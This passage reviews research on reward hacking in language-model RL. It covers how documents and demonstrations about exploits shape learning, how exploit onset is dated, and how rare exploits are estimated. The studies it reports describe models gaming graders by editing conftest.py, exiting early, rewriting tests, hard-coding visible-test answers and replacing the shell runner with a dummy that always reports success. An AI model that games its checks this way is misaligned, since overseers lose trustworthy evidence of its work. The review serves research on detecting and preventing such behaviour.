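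The document setting includes RL with the exploits enabled and with them disabled, which covers two of the four runs in the design. But all three exploitable settings give Olmo facts about the exploits in some way, so they can't show what it would have learned without those facts.

#### Runs with documents only and RL only

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling that gap. The Meta study mainly concerns how exploits spread when coding agents share their work. To create agents that exploit graders, the researchers trained four models on 49,152 documents about the same three exploits, then on 50,000 conversations from which they had removed any mention of reward hacking, and then for 500 steps of GRPO on difficult contest problems. All four learned to exploit the grader, although the RL prompt did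 not mention exploits.

For two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Gemma 3 12B, the researchers also made versions with only the documents and versions with only RL. Both kinds rarely passed the exploitable grader, so the researchers had to let them make more attempts to collect enough passing submissions. A successful exploit must pass that grader, so neither the documents nor RL alone can have produced many exploits, whereas the two combined did.

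This is good evidence that knowing facts about exploits beforehand changes how strongly RL teaches a model to use them. The study lacks a run with the documents and a sound grader, which would show whether RL that never rewards exploits could also turn the facts into behaviour. It reports that the control models' exploits barely spread to other agents, but not how often the control models used exploits themselves.

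The documents described all three exploits, but the models came to prefer different ones, so the facts a model learns about exploits do not fully determine which one RL reinforces. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the program early, while the larger Qwen model mostly used conftest.py. The Qwen models also learned to store the answers to visible tests, which was not one of the three exploits under study.

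#### Approval and disapproval in the documents

The Meta documents describe the exploits as misaligned behaviour, and the models learned them anyway. In a separate setting where the prompt explained the exploits, forbidding them only delayed and modestly reduced exploitation.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the opposite attitude. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws, mixed with an equal share of ordinary text. They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using either an exploitable grader or one with the flaws repaired. They also ran RL with each grader without first training on the documents. Each setup with the exploitable grader had four or five runs.

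The models reached an exploit rate of about 100% with or without the documents. The document-trained models got there sooner, with nearly all of their runs exploiting after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps. Because every prompt contained hints about the exploits, even the models without documents knew about them. The faster learning therefore shows only how approval and further exposure affect a model that already knows about the exploits.

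The document-trained models were also more misaligned after learning to exploit. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. All four document-trained runs scored above all five others, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Jose and Stastny had hoped the documents would lower the scores, because they had made the model describe reward hacking as acceptable when questioned.

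In another experiment, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which reward hack favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. Neither the documents nor RL alone made the model much more consequentialist, but the two together did. A belief about what kind of model uses exploits can therefore have little visible effect until RL teaches the model to use them.

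It is less clear whether a model has to believe the facts. The *research note on negated reward hacking* proposes comparing documents that present the exploits as real with ones that present them as false. If both kinds led models to exploit their graders during RL, exposure to the descriptions would matter more than belief in them.

### Demonstrations in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* varies the demonstrations a model sees before RL. In its arithmetic game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The model can pass honestly by writing a correct expression, or it can exploit the grader by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate exact check of the arithmetic, not used in training, shows which passes are exploits.

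The exploit demonstrations were unintended. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example responses, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits that o4-mini used after failing to find a solution.

Of eight models that went straight into RL, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The researchers then trained the other six on o4-mini's responses and repeated RL. All six began the second round with exploit rates near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% in a final test that always took its most probable next token, compared with 85% under ordinary random sampling.

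The low rate at the start of RL suggests that the demonstrations did little on their own, at least on this task. The runs with no SFT are a weaker control, because SFT also taught the models o4-mini's reasoning and the format of the task. A better control is the run mentioned earlier, in which the researchers removed the exploits from the SFT data but still trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on more than 15,000 responses. That model hardly ever exploited the test and solved about 78% of problems honestly. A small number of demonstrations therefore determined whether RL on this exploitable grader led to honest work or to exploitation.

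That result doesn't hold for every model. Even after the demonstrations, the exploit rate stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. But Llama 3.1 8B did learn to exploit when Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained it on documents. They started from the base model, and its most common exploit needed only one line of code to end the program. A model's resistance in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will resist in another.

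#### How many demonstrations it takes

The researchers built SFT sets of 2,000 responses each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three small models they tested began exploiting earlier when the set contained more exploits. Llama 3.2 3B eventually exploited at a rate of about 80% with all three sets. With the 5% set, the rate levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With the 10% and 20% sets, it levelled off between 45% and 52% in both Qwen models.

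The share of exploits in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 exploits among 15,599 responses, but reached 80% after training on 100 exploits among 2,000. The larger set also gave the model far more practice at honest solutions, which could have reduced its need for exploits.

Demonstrations may also affect which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on demonstrations and then with RL, rewrote the test in almost every exploit, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, changed the target number every time. The models also differ in size, but the results are consistent with SFT teaching a specific exploit that RL then made more common.

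#### From the arithmetic game to other coding tasks

The researchers also tested three models on HumanEval's short Python problems before SFT, after SFT and after RL on the arithmetic game. Each problem had up to three visible tests and some hidden ones. GPT-5-nano judged whether each solution was an exploit. The exploits usually stored the answers to the visible tests. The exploit rate rose from 0.04 before SFT to 0.41 after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 0.03 after SFT and rose to 0.17 after RL.

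Qwen3-8B gives the clearest sign that RL was needed for the effect to appear on other tasks. The larger rise in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B can't be attributed to the demonstrations, because that model also learned to exploit the arithmetic game through RL alone.

These rates are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all attempts, so a rate can rise even if the model exploits no more often. If a model passes honestly 60 times in 100 attempts and exploits 5 times, its rate is 8%. If its honest passes later fall to 20 while its exploits stay at 5, the rate rises to 20%. The judging model also adds some uncertainty. Its agreement with human judges ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

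The researchers conclude that the models generalised a disposition to exploit graders rather than a technique, since the models rewrote the test in the arithmetic game but stored answers on HumanEval. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because in both tasks the model is asked to edit the same two kinds of file and told that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. A broad habit of making visible tests pass would transfer between the tasks just as a drive to score highly would.

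In a related experiment, the researchers reduced the reward for exploits by up to three quarters, which lowered the HumanEval rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL from 0.38 to as low as 0.15. That is still above its rate of 0.03 before SFT, so the demonstrations, the remaining reward for exploits, or both must have had an effect.

### When RL finds exploits without help

Models can also discover exploits during RL without documents, demonstrations or hints. Qwen3-4B did so in Wong and colleagues' experiments, although its prompt named the function it could replace. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on varied, exploitable coding environments without telling either model about the exploits. Both learned to use them, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

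Some of the exploits were inventive. In one environment, the researchers had varied the tests to keep any single trick from working everywhere. GPT-OSS still defeated the tests by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success.

GPT-OSS 120B thus learned to exploit the grader without documents in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, but failed to do so in the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, even after training on 70,000 documents about exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov ordered their tasks to encourage exploration, and their environments offered many more ways to exploit the grader. The chance of stumbling on an exploit during RL probably mattered more than prior knowledge of exploits.

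The table sets out which kind of knowledge each study of exploitation varied and how RL with an exploitable grader turned out.

| Study | Knowledge varied | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (Anthropic) | The idea that Claude exploits, with claims about its graders | Exploitation rose | Exploitation rose, with more reasoning about reward |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Facts, in documents or prompts | Claude reportedly rarely found exploits | Learned to exploit |
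| Golechha and colleagues | Facts, in documents, prompts or both | No such run | Olmo learned in every setting, GPT-OSS only with prompts |
| Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (Meta) | Facts, with disapproval | Rarely passed the grader | All four models learned to exploit |
| Jose and Stastny | Approval, with facts already in every prompt | About 100% | About 100%, sooner |
| *Countdown-Code* | Demonstrations | Two of eight models learned to exploit | Two of the other six reached high rates |

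In these studies, knowledge of exploits alone produced low exploit rates, and it had a larger effect when RL rewarded exploits. The evidence is strongest for facts and demonstrations, because the Meta study and *Countdown-Code* each include a run with the same RL but without the added knowledge. The evidence is weaker for teaching a model that similar models exploit their graders, because Hu and colleagues combined that idea with claims about the graders themselves.

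These results don't settle whether the models learned a few exploit patterns or a score drive, because most of the training environments rewarded the same exploits that the documents or demonstrations had taught. To separate the two better, researchers could build an environment with six exploits of similar difficulty and describe only three of them in the documents. If RL made only those three more common, knowledge of particular exploits would explain the result. If all six became more common, that would mean the documents had encouraged a wider search for exploits. Researchers could then swap the two groups of three in a second set of runs to check that the undescribed exploits were not simply easier to find.

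## Tracking the exploit rate through an RL run

Testing a model only before and after RL shows how far the exploit rate rose, but not when the rise began. The timing can help explain where the behaviour came from. An exploit that appears in the first few steps was probably already a habit of the model, whereas one that first appears after hundreds of steps may be one the model found through RL. To follow the rate, researchers need a definition of onset, checkpoints close enough together to catch the rise, and a way to estimate the rate while exploits are too rare to count.

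### When exploitation begins

Onset is the training step at which the exploit rate begins a sustained rise. Finding that step requires a rule for when a sustained rise begins, and reasonable rules can give onsets that differ by a hundred steps or more. The invented figures below describe one run with an all-or-nothing grader, so the average reward is the share of honest passes plus the share of exploits.

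| Step | Honest passes | Exploits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 30% | 14% | 0.44 |
| 150 | 15% | 28% | 0.43 |
| 200 | 3% | 60% | 0.63 |

Onset falls at step 50 if it is defined as the first checkpoint whose exploit rate is clearly above the starting rate and stays above it. Wong and colleagues count a model as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct responses, which puts onset at step 150. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits, which is step 200.

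Noise rarely triggers the halfway rule, but by the time the exploit rate reaches half, RL has been reinforcing the exploit for 150 steps, so the rule is a poor guide to what started the rise. It also finds no onset in a run that levels off below half, as one *Countdown-Code* model did at about 19%. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for runs that never reach half, so an average over runs would depend on how long training continued. The median avoids this problem if more than half of the runs reach the threshold.

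Onset also varies widely between runs. Deng and colleagues collected 325 RL runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of model size, problem order, learning rate and number of attempts per problem. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem and when problems were ordered from easy to hard. A higher starting exploit rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average.

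They reduced this error to 11.3% with a simulator. For each problem, it assigns probabilities to a correct answer, an exploit and neither, samples attempts, and adjusts the probabilities using rules fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. When they used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, real runs trained almost twice as long before exploits took over.

Two runs can therefore have very different exploit rates at step 100 even if both end at the same rate. Comparisons of graders or starting checkpoints are more reliable when they cover the whole curve and include several runs for each grader or checkpoint.

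### Judges with a planted bias

When the grader is a judging model, the onset of exploitation is harder to find, because the judge may have many biases and nobody knows the true quality of the responses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting one known bias at a time. One judge scores each response against a rubric, and this score is the clean reward. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The model trains on the sum, called the proxy reward.

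The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a fixed structure such as three labelled parts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) or medical questions (HealthBench), with one run for each combination of task and feature. In six of the eight runs, the clean reward eventually levelled off or fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

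Their onset rule requires two signals, each averaged over five steps, to reach its own threshold: the gap between proxy and clean reward, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

| Task and planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
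| HealthBench, closing phrase | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The two signals are less independent than they look. The gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus, so thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16% to 24% of responses earning it. The rule identifies when the feature spreads, and can therefore mark an onset while the clean reward is still improving.

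The odds ratio in the last column compares good responses with poor ones over the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that tends to accompany good work spreads early because the clean reward reinforces it too. The results mostly fit this explanation, but the highest ratio belongs to the third-earliest onset. With one run per setting, the difference between steps 68 and 91 could be chance, but a difference of 400 steps is much harder to explain that way. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset for HealthBench words from step 133 to step 70.

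After onset, the feature usually spread quickly, but the fixed structure took about 140 steps to rise from a 20% share to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the structure and at least 95% of the time with the others. The structure probably spread slowly because the model was less able to produce it, so the steepness of a curve doesn't measure only how willing a model is to exploit.

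In the remaining two runs (closing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench), no exploitation appeared and the two rewards stayed close together. Given those success rates, the model probably did not lack the ability. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to encounter them often, and that longer training might change the result, but they did not test this. Each setting had only one run of limited length, so the absence of exploitation is weak evidence of what another run would do.

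The clean reward comes from a judging model that has its own biases, although its scores differed from human scores by an average of only 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Benchmarks give a separate check. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with no planted bias and fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The run with the bonus for particular words reached 44.4, which is higher than before training but lower than the unbiased run.

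### How often to save checkpoints

Biddulph and Carroll (*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, 2026) select checkpoints by how much the reward has risen, to study how often a model's reasoning mentions an exploit as exploitation grows. They start with the earliest checkpoint that has a recorded reward, then select the next one whose reward is at least 0.05 higher, and repeat this to the end of the run. They always include the checkpoint with the highest reward.

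In the invented run above, this rule selects only steps 0 and 200. From step 50 to step 150, exploits rise from 2% to 28% while the average reward barely changes, because the new exploits replace a roughly equal number of honest passes. The average reward can fail to reveal a shift from honest work to exploitation whenever the grader gives both the same reward.

The rule can also miss early growth. If exploits rise from 0.1% to 4% and honest passes stay the same, the reward rises by only 0.039. In log-odds, this increase in exploits is as large as the later one from 4% to 63%. Researchers also need this early part of the run most to learn how the exploit became established.

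Another limit is how often the researchers save the model. Biddulph and Carroll saved every 2, 5 or 10 steps, depending on the task, with the shortest interval where the reward changed most suddenly. They acknowledge that longer intervals could skip some reward levels. In a task that rewarded agreeing with certain users' delusions, none of their RL checkpoints had an exploit rate below 20%. The model may have agreed that often from the start, or the early rise may have happened between checkpoints.

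How often to save checkpoints depends on how fast the exploit rate rises. In Wang and colleagues' run with HealthBench words, the share of responses with the feature rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. Saving every 50 steps would produce one checkpoint during that rise, while saving every 5 would produce four. In the experiment described below, EleutherAI spaced its checkpoints logarithmically, which covers the first steps well but leaves wide gaps later, where several of Wang and colleagues' onsets fell.

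Researchers can plot the curve from the training log alone, because RL produces attempts at every step and the log can keep them with their scores. With 256 attempts at a step and a true rate of 5%, the logged rate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, and by more if the step draws unusually hard problems. Researchers still need saved checkpoints to test the model on a fixed set of tasks or to change its beliefs. They can save checkpoints often and limit storage by keeping only the recent ones, plus the whole series around any rise in the logged rate.

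Wang and colleagues tested AI agents as auditors, asking them to date the onset of exploitation from the training log without seeing the clean reward. In one trial, the agent compared only the beginning and end of the run. It correctly recognised exploitation but dated the onset to step 631, the end of the run, when it was actually at step 116. More successful agents first sampled the whole run coarsely to find a suspicious feature, then measured how common it was at several steps and looked more closely at the steps where it became more common.

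### When a sample contains no exploits

Before onset, an evaluation will often find no exploits. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For 300 attempts, this is the 1% limit mentioned earlier, a rate at which exploits would appear constantly during RL.

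An RL run samples far more attempts than most evaluations. The table gives the chance of at least one exploit in an evaluation of 300 attempts, in one RL step of 256 attempts, and in a run of 200 such steps, if the exploit rate stays constant.

| True exploit rate | Evaluation | One RL step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 2.5% | 99.4% |
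| 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 40% |

If a model exploits its grader in 0.1% of attempts, close to Qwen3-4B's starting rate in the LeetCode runs, an evaluation of 300 attempts would probably find no exploits, but ten RL steps would have a 92% chance of producing at least one. One update may not be enough to make the exploit spread, but a team whose evaluation found none could still see exploits early in the run.

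The arithmetic assumes that every problem has the same exploit rate. An average of 0.1% could also come from a model that always exploits one problem in a thousand and never exploits the rest. A step that draws 16 of those problems would include the exploited one only 1.6% of the time. When it did, all the attempts at that problem would have the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. Rates for individual problems are therefore worth recording as well as the average.

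*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such differences. It measures how probable a behaviour is on each query, then forecasts how many queries in a larger set will exceed a given probability, even when none in the evaluation did. Its tests concern harmful answers about dangerous substances, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for exploits that depend on a long sequence of actions.

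### Estimating rare exploits from steered samples

If a model exploits its grader at a rate of p, ordinary sampling yields about one exploit per 1/p attempts, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes for rare events in general. Importance sampling can reduce the number of attempts needed. Researchers steer the model towards exploits so that they see many more of them, then give each one less weight to correct for the steering.

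EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS 20B with problems from its djinn collection. The method assumes that a model usually reasons about an exploit before using it, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, to answer coding problems with exploits and no written reasoning.
2. Let the donor write reasoning before its answers. In about a third of cases it still produces a working exploit, usually after reasoning about how to fool the grader.
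3. Insert the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the reasoning of the checkpoint under study, and let the checkpoint continue.
4. Record whether the result is an exploit, how probable the checkpoint finds the inserted opening, and how probable the donor finds it.

Write p(y) for the probability that the checkpoint would produce the opening y without help, and q(y) for the donor's probability of producing it. The checkpoint's exploit rate is a sum over all possible openings:

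P(exploit) = Σ p(y) × P(exploit | y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(exploit) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × P(exploit | y)

This is now an average over openings drawn from the donor. With m such openings, the estimate for one problem is therefore

(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. EleutherAI then averages over the problems. The formula requires that the donor could produce any opening that the checkpoint could.

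Suppose a checkpoint opens one in 10,000 attempts with a question about what the tests leave out, and exploits the grader in half of those attempts. This adds 0.00005 to the exploit rate, or one exploit per 20,000 attempts. If the donor writes this opening 20% of the time, 100 samples will contain about 20 such openings and 10 exploits. Each exploit has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate from these 100 samples is 10 × 0.0005/100 = 0.00005, which matches the true figure.

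Now suppose the same checkpoint opens with ordinary reasoning in 90% of attempts, and one in 1,000 of these ends in an accidental exploit. This second route adds 0.0009 to the exploit rate, 18 times as much as the first route, which brings the true rate to 0.00095. If the donor writes ordinary openings only 1% of the time, 100 samples will contain about one, and it will almost never lead to an exploit, so the estimate usually stays near 0.00005. About once in 1,000 repetitions, an accidental exploit appears and raises the estimate to about 0.9, so the estimates are right on average even though nearly all of them are far too low.

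#### How well the estimates worked

EleutherAI trained the model on one set of exploit types, tested it on others, and compared the estimates with rates from ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

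At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by factors of roughly 60 to 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. The later estimates were much closer, but by then ordinary sampling worked well. Some exceeded 100%, which is possible because the formula doesn't limit the weights.

The model's reasoning explains most of the early error. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents in ordinary work, which the donor's openings rarely imitate. Reward doesn't depend on intent, so an RL run could reinforce such accidents before the model reasoned about its grader. The model could then form a habit of exploiting without a score drive, although EleutherAI observed this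 pattern under SFT on exploits, not under RL.

For four exploit types that appeared late, the estimated rate at checkpoint 25 was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. At earlier checkpoints, ordinary sampling found none of these exploits. Finding none in about 4,000 attempts is still consistent with a rate near 0.08%, so the measurements could not confirm or refute the much lower estimates for those checkpoints.

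The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would eventually exceed a 10% rate. It scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen type that exceeded 10% ranks above one that did not. The donor's openings gave an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.82 for openings from an unrelated model's donor and 0.52 for openings that Claude wrote on request.

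The test was easy, however, because the slope mainly had to distinguish training on exploits from other training. Of the ten cases that stayed below 10%, eight came from models trained on other data and only two from the model that had learned exploits. A random ranking would place those two below the six successful types one time in 28. EleutherAI chose SFT because it was cheaper and more predictable than RL, and says the method still needs testing in real RL runs. Those runs may also produce exploits that nobody has thought to train a donor on.

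The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no donor and samples only from the model under study. It uses the model's internal representations to judge which partial responses seem likely to end in the rare event, and regularly shifts more of the sampling to them. Accidental exploits could be difficult for this method too, if the first part of the response is indistinguishable from honest work.

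### Rising acceptance with falling correctness

Once exploits are common enough to sample easily, the difficulty is recognising them among the attempts that pass. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small task in which every exploit is easy to identify. The model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. A correct answer has all 12 digits right, but the grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the last two digits right and at least one earlier digit wrong, so the model can pass by copying it.

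The researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2-0.5B a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that fail. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with only 320 attempts in total, and repeated this with five seeds.

| Share of test responses | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

The grader rewards a correct answer and a copied hint equally, but copying grew faster. It began as the more common way to pass, so more of the updates reinforced it. It may also spread more easily, since the same action works on every prompt. Moya and colleagues derive equations for this growth. The same pattern appeared in all five seeds and in five runs from a different SFT mixture.

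Anyone watching the reward would have seen an almost perfect run. The researchers prove that a more detailed record would not necessarily help. Suppose the record contains every prompt, response, score and update, but no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. Training would proceed identically whether all the accepted responses were correct or many were wrong, so the record has the same distribution in both cases, and a monitor that relies on it alone can't tell them apart.

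This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that agents could date exploitation without seeing the clean reward, because those agents had extra information about correctness. They had their own idea of what a good answer looks like, for example that it doesn't need to end by praising itself. This helps them catch exploits that look odd, but it would probably fail for a plausible answer that is wrong.

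Independently checking 100 randomly chosen accepted responses would estimate the share that are exploits to within about 10 percentage points. Moya and colleagues also used such checks to correct the updates during training. When they checked a quarter of accepted responses, an average of 72 per run, final correctness was 95.2%.

### Discovered during RL or already present

In the digit task, RL amplified an exploit that the model already used in 39.1% of responses. In other runs, the model may have been very unlikely to produce the exploit at the start. This difference affects what developers choose to repair, because cleaning the SFT data can remove an inherited exploit but won't stop RL from finding a new one.

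A starting rate near zero does not show that RL discovered the exploit, because the curve can look similar whether or not the model first trained on demonstrations. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that had trained on demonstrations began RL near zero, and some learned to exploit within 100 steps. Two other models learned to exploit without demonstrations.

Almost any exploit has some probability under the starting model, so a more practical test is whether that model would have produced it without any updates. If the first exploit in a run appears after 20,000 attempts, researchers can sample several times that many from the starting checkpoint, using the same prompts and sampling settings. If exploits appear at a similar rate, RL only had to amplify them. If none appear, earlier updates probably made the exploit more likely, perhaps by teaching the model to handle files.

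| Record | Exploit already present | Exploit discovered during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Large sample from the starting checkpoint | Contains the exploit | Doesn't contain it |
| First exploits in the training log | Appear in the first steps, often on several problems | Appear later, after related behaviour has changed |
| Earlier training data, where public | May contain examples of the exploit | Contains none |
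| Repeated runs from the same checkpoint | Usually learn the same exploit | Differ more in which exploit they learn, if any |

No single row is conclusive. Onset varies between identical runs even when the exploit was present from the start, so scattered timing is only weak evidence of discovery. The probability that the starting checkpoint assigns to one recorded exploit is a poor substitute for a large sample, because the model could write the same trick in many other ways. In EleutherAI's prediction test, the probability of example exploits did no better than chance.

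The log should record which problem each attempt was for, since an exploit may begin on a few problems and barely affect the average. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared checkpoints of small GPT-2-scale models, looking for cases where the learned reward rose and a judge's score fell. In three of 12 settings, this happened on individual prompts but not in the averages. Some of these prompt-level cases could be noise, because a single response's score may rise or fall by chance.

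By the practical test, the run_tests() exploit in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs was already present, at a rate of 0.09%, even though the researchers had not taught it to the model. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, GPT-OSS 120B replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy. This exploit is a better candidate for discovery during RL, but only a large sample from the model before RL could show whether it was new.

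## Calculating how much selection by reward explains

An exploit may take over an RL run because it was already fairly common at the start, or because it scored much better than the alternatives. Researchers can't tell which from a plot of its rate over training, but they can borrow a calculation from population genetics. How fast a gene variant spreads depends on how common it already is and how many more offspring its carriers leave than the rest of the population. In RL, attempts correspond to organisms and reward corresponds to offspring. Researchers can therefore measure how common an exploit is at the start of a run and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, calculate how fast it should spread, and compare that with how fast it actually spreads.

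### From GRPO's update to a growth equation

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives such an equation. The company used it to predict how RL would change Beam, its first open-weight model, after the SFT checkpoint. Other developers had reported that most alignment-relevant behaviours are in place by that checkpoint. Reflection agrees that it is informative, but found that RL can greatly change how common a behaviour is.

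The derivation starts with the effect of one GRPO batch on a behaviour's log-weight, a number whose exponential is proportional to the behaviour's probability:

change in log-weight = c × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and c is a constant that depends on the learning rate and other training settings. The formula includes π because each attempt contributes separately to the training update, so a common behaviour makes more contributions per batch than a rare one.

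Let A₁ be the average advantage of attempts that use an exploit and A₀ that of all other attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so the advantages average to zero:

πA₁ + (1 − π)A₀ = 0

The selective advantage g is A₁ − A₀, the number of within-group standard deviations by which the exploit outscores the alternatives. Solving for the averages gives A₁ = (1 − π)g and A₀ = −πg. One batch therefore raises the exploit's log-weight by cgπ(1 − π) and lowers that of the other attempts by the same amount. The log-odds, L, are the difference between these log-weights, so they change at the rate

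dL/dt ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π)

This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing variants in a population. At any given prevalence, the log-odds move at a rate proportional to g. RL amplifies the exploit if g is positive and suppresses it if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the exploit stays near its SFT rate.

In the earlier group of eight attempts, two passed honestly, one edited the test file and five failed. Editing has a selective advantage of +1.48 under the exploitable grader and −0.66 under the sound grader.

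#### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

The simplest version of the replicator equation assumes that an exploit's log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Suppose that amount is 0.05. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of attempts has log-odds of −6.91. To appear in half of attempts, it must reach log-odds of 0, which takes 6.91/0.05, or about 138 steps. An exploit that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.60 and takes about 92 steps, only 46 fewer, although it starts out ten times as common.

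Reflection's equation gives a very different answer because its rate of change also depends on π(1 − π), which is tiny for a rare exploit. The table compares the two versions, with the gain in Reflection's version set to 0.05 per step at the point where half of attempts use the exploit.

| Starting exploit rate | Steps to reach half, constant gain | Steps to reach half, Reflection's equation with constant g |
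|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 138 | about 5,060 |
| 1% | 92 | about 540 |

In Reflection's version, the rarer exploit takes about nine times as long as the more common one, compared with 1.5 times under a constant gain. A training log can help show which version fits a run better. Wong and colleagues' run_tests() exploit started at 0.09% and took over after 80 to 100 steps. If an exploit with that starting rate reaches half of attempts at step 90, it would have passed 1% at about step 31 under a constant gain. Under Reflection's equation, it would have stayed below 1% until about step 81 and then risen abruptly.

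### Reflection's test on 318 runs

Reflection measured π and g at step 0, using a few dozen scored groups of attempts. It fitted c on one completed run and reused that value for the others. A team with a different training recipe would have to fit c again.

The main test concerned reward, not misbehaviour. Applying the same approach to the reward itself, Reflection predicts that the average reward R rises at the rate

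dR/dt = cσ

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Training progresses quickly while attempts at the same prompt earn different rewards and stops when they all earn the same. Across 318 post-training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in the components of the reward was 0.79. A simpler prediction, based only on how well the model would do if it always produced the best of several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring these figures, the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the simpler prediction for about 21%.

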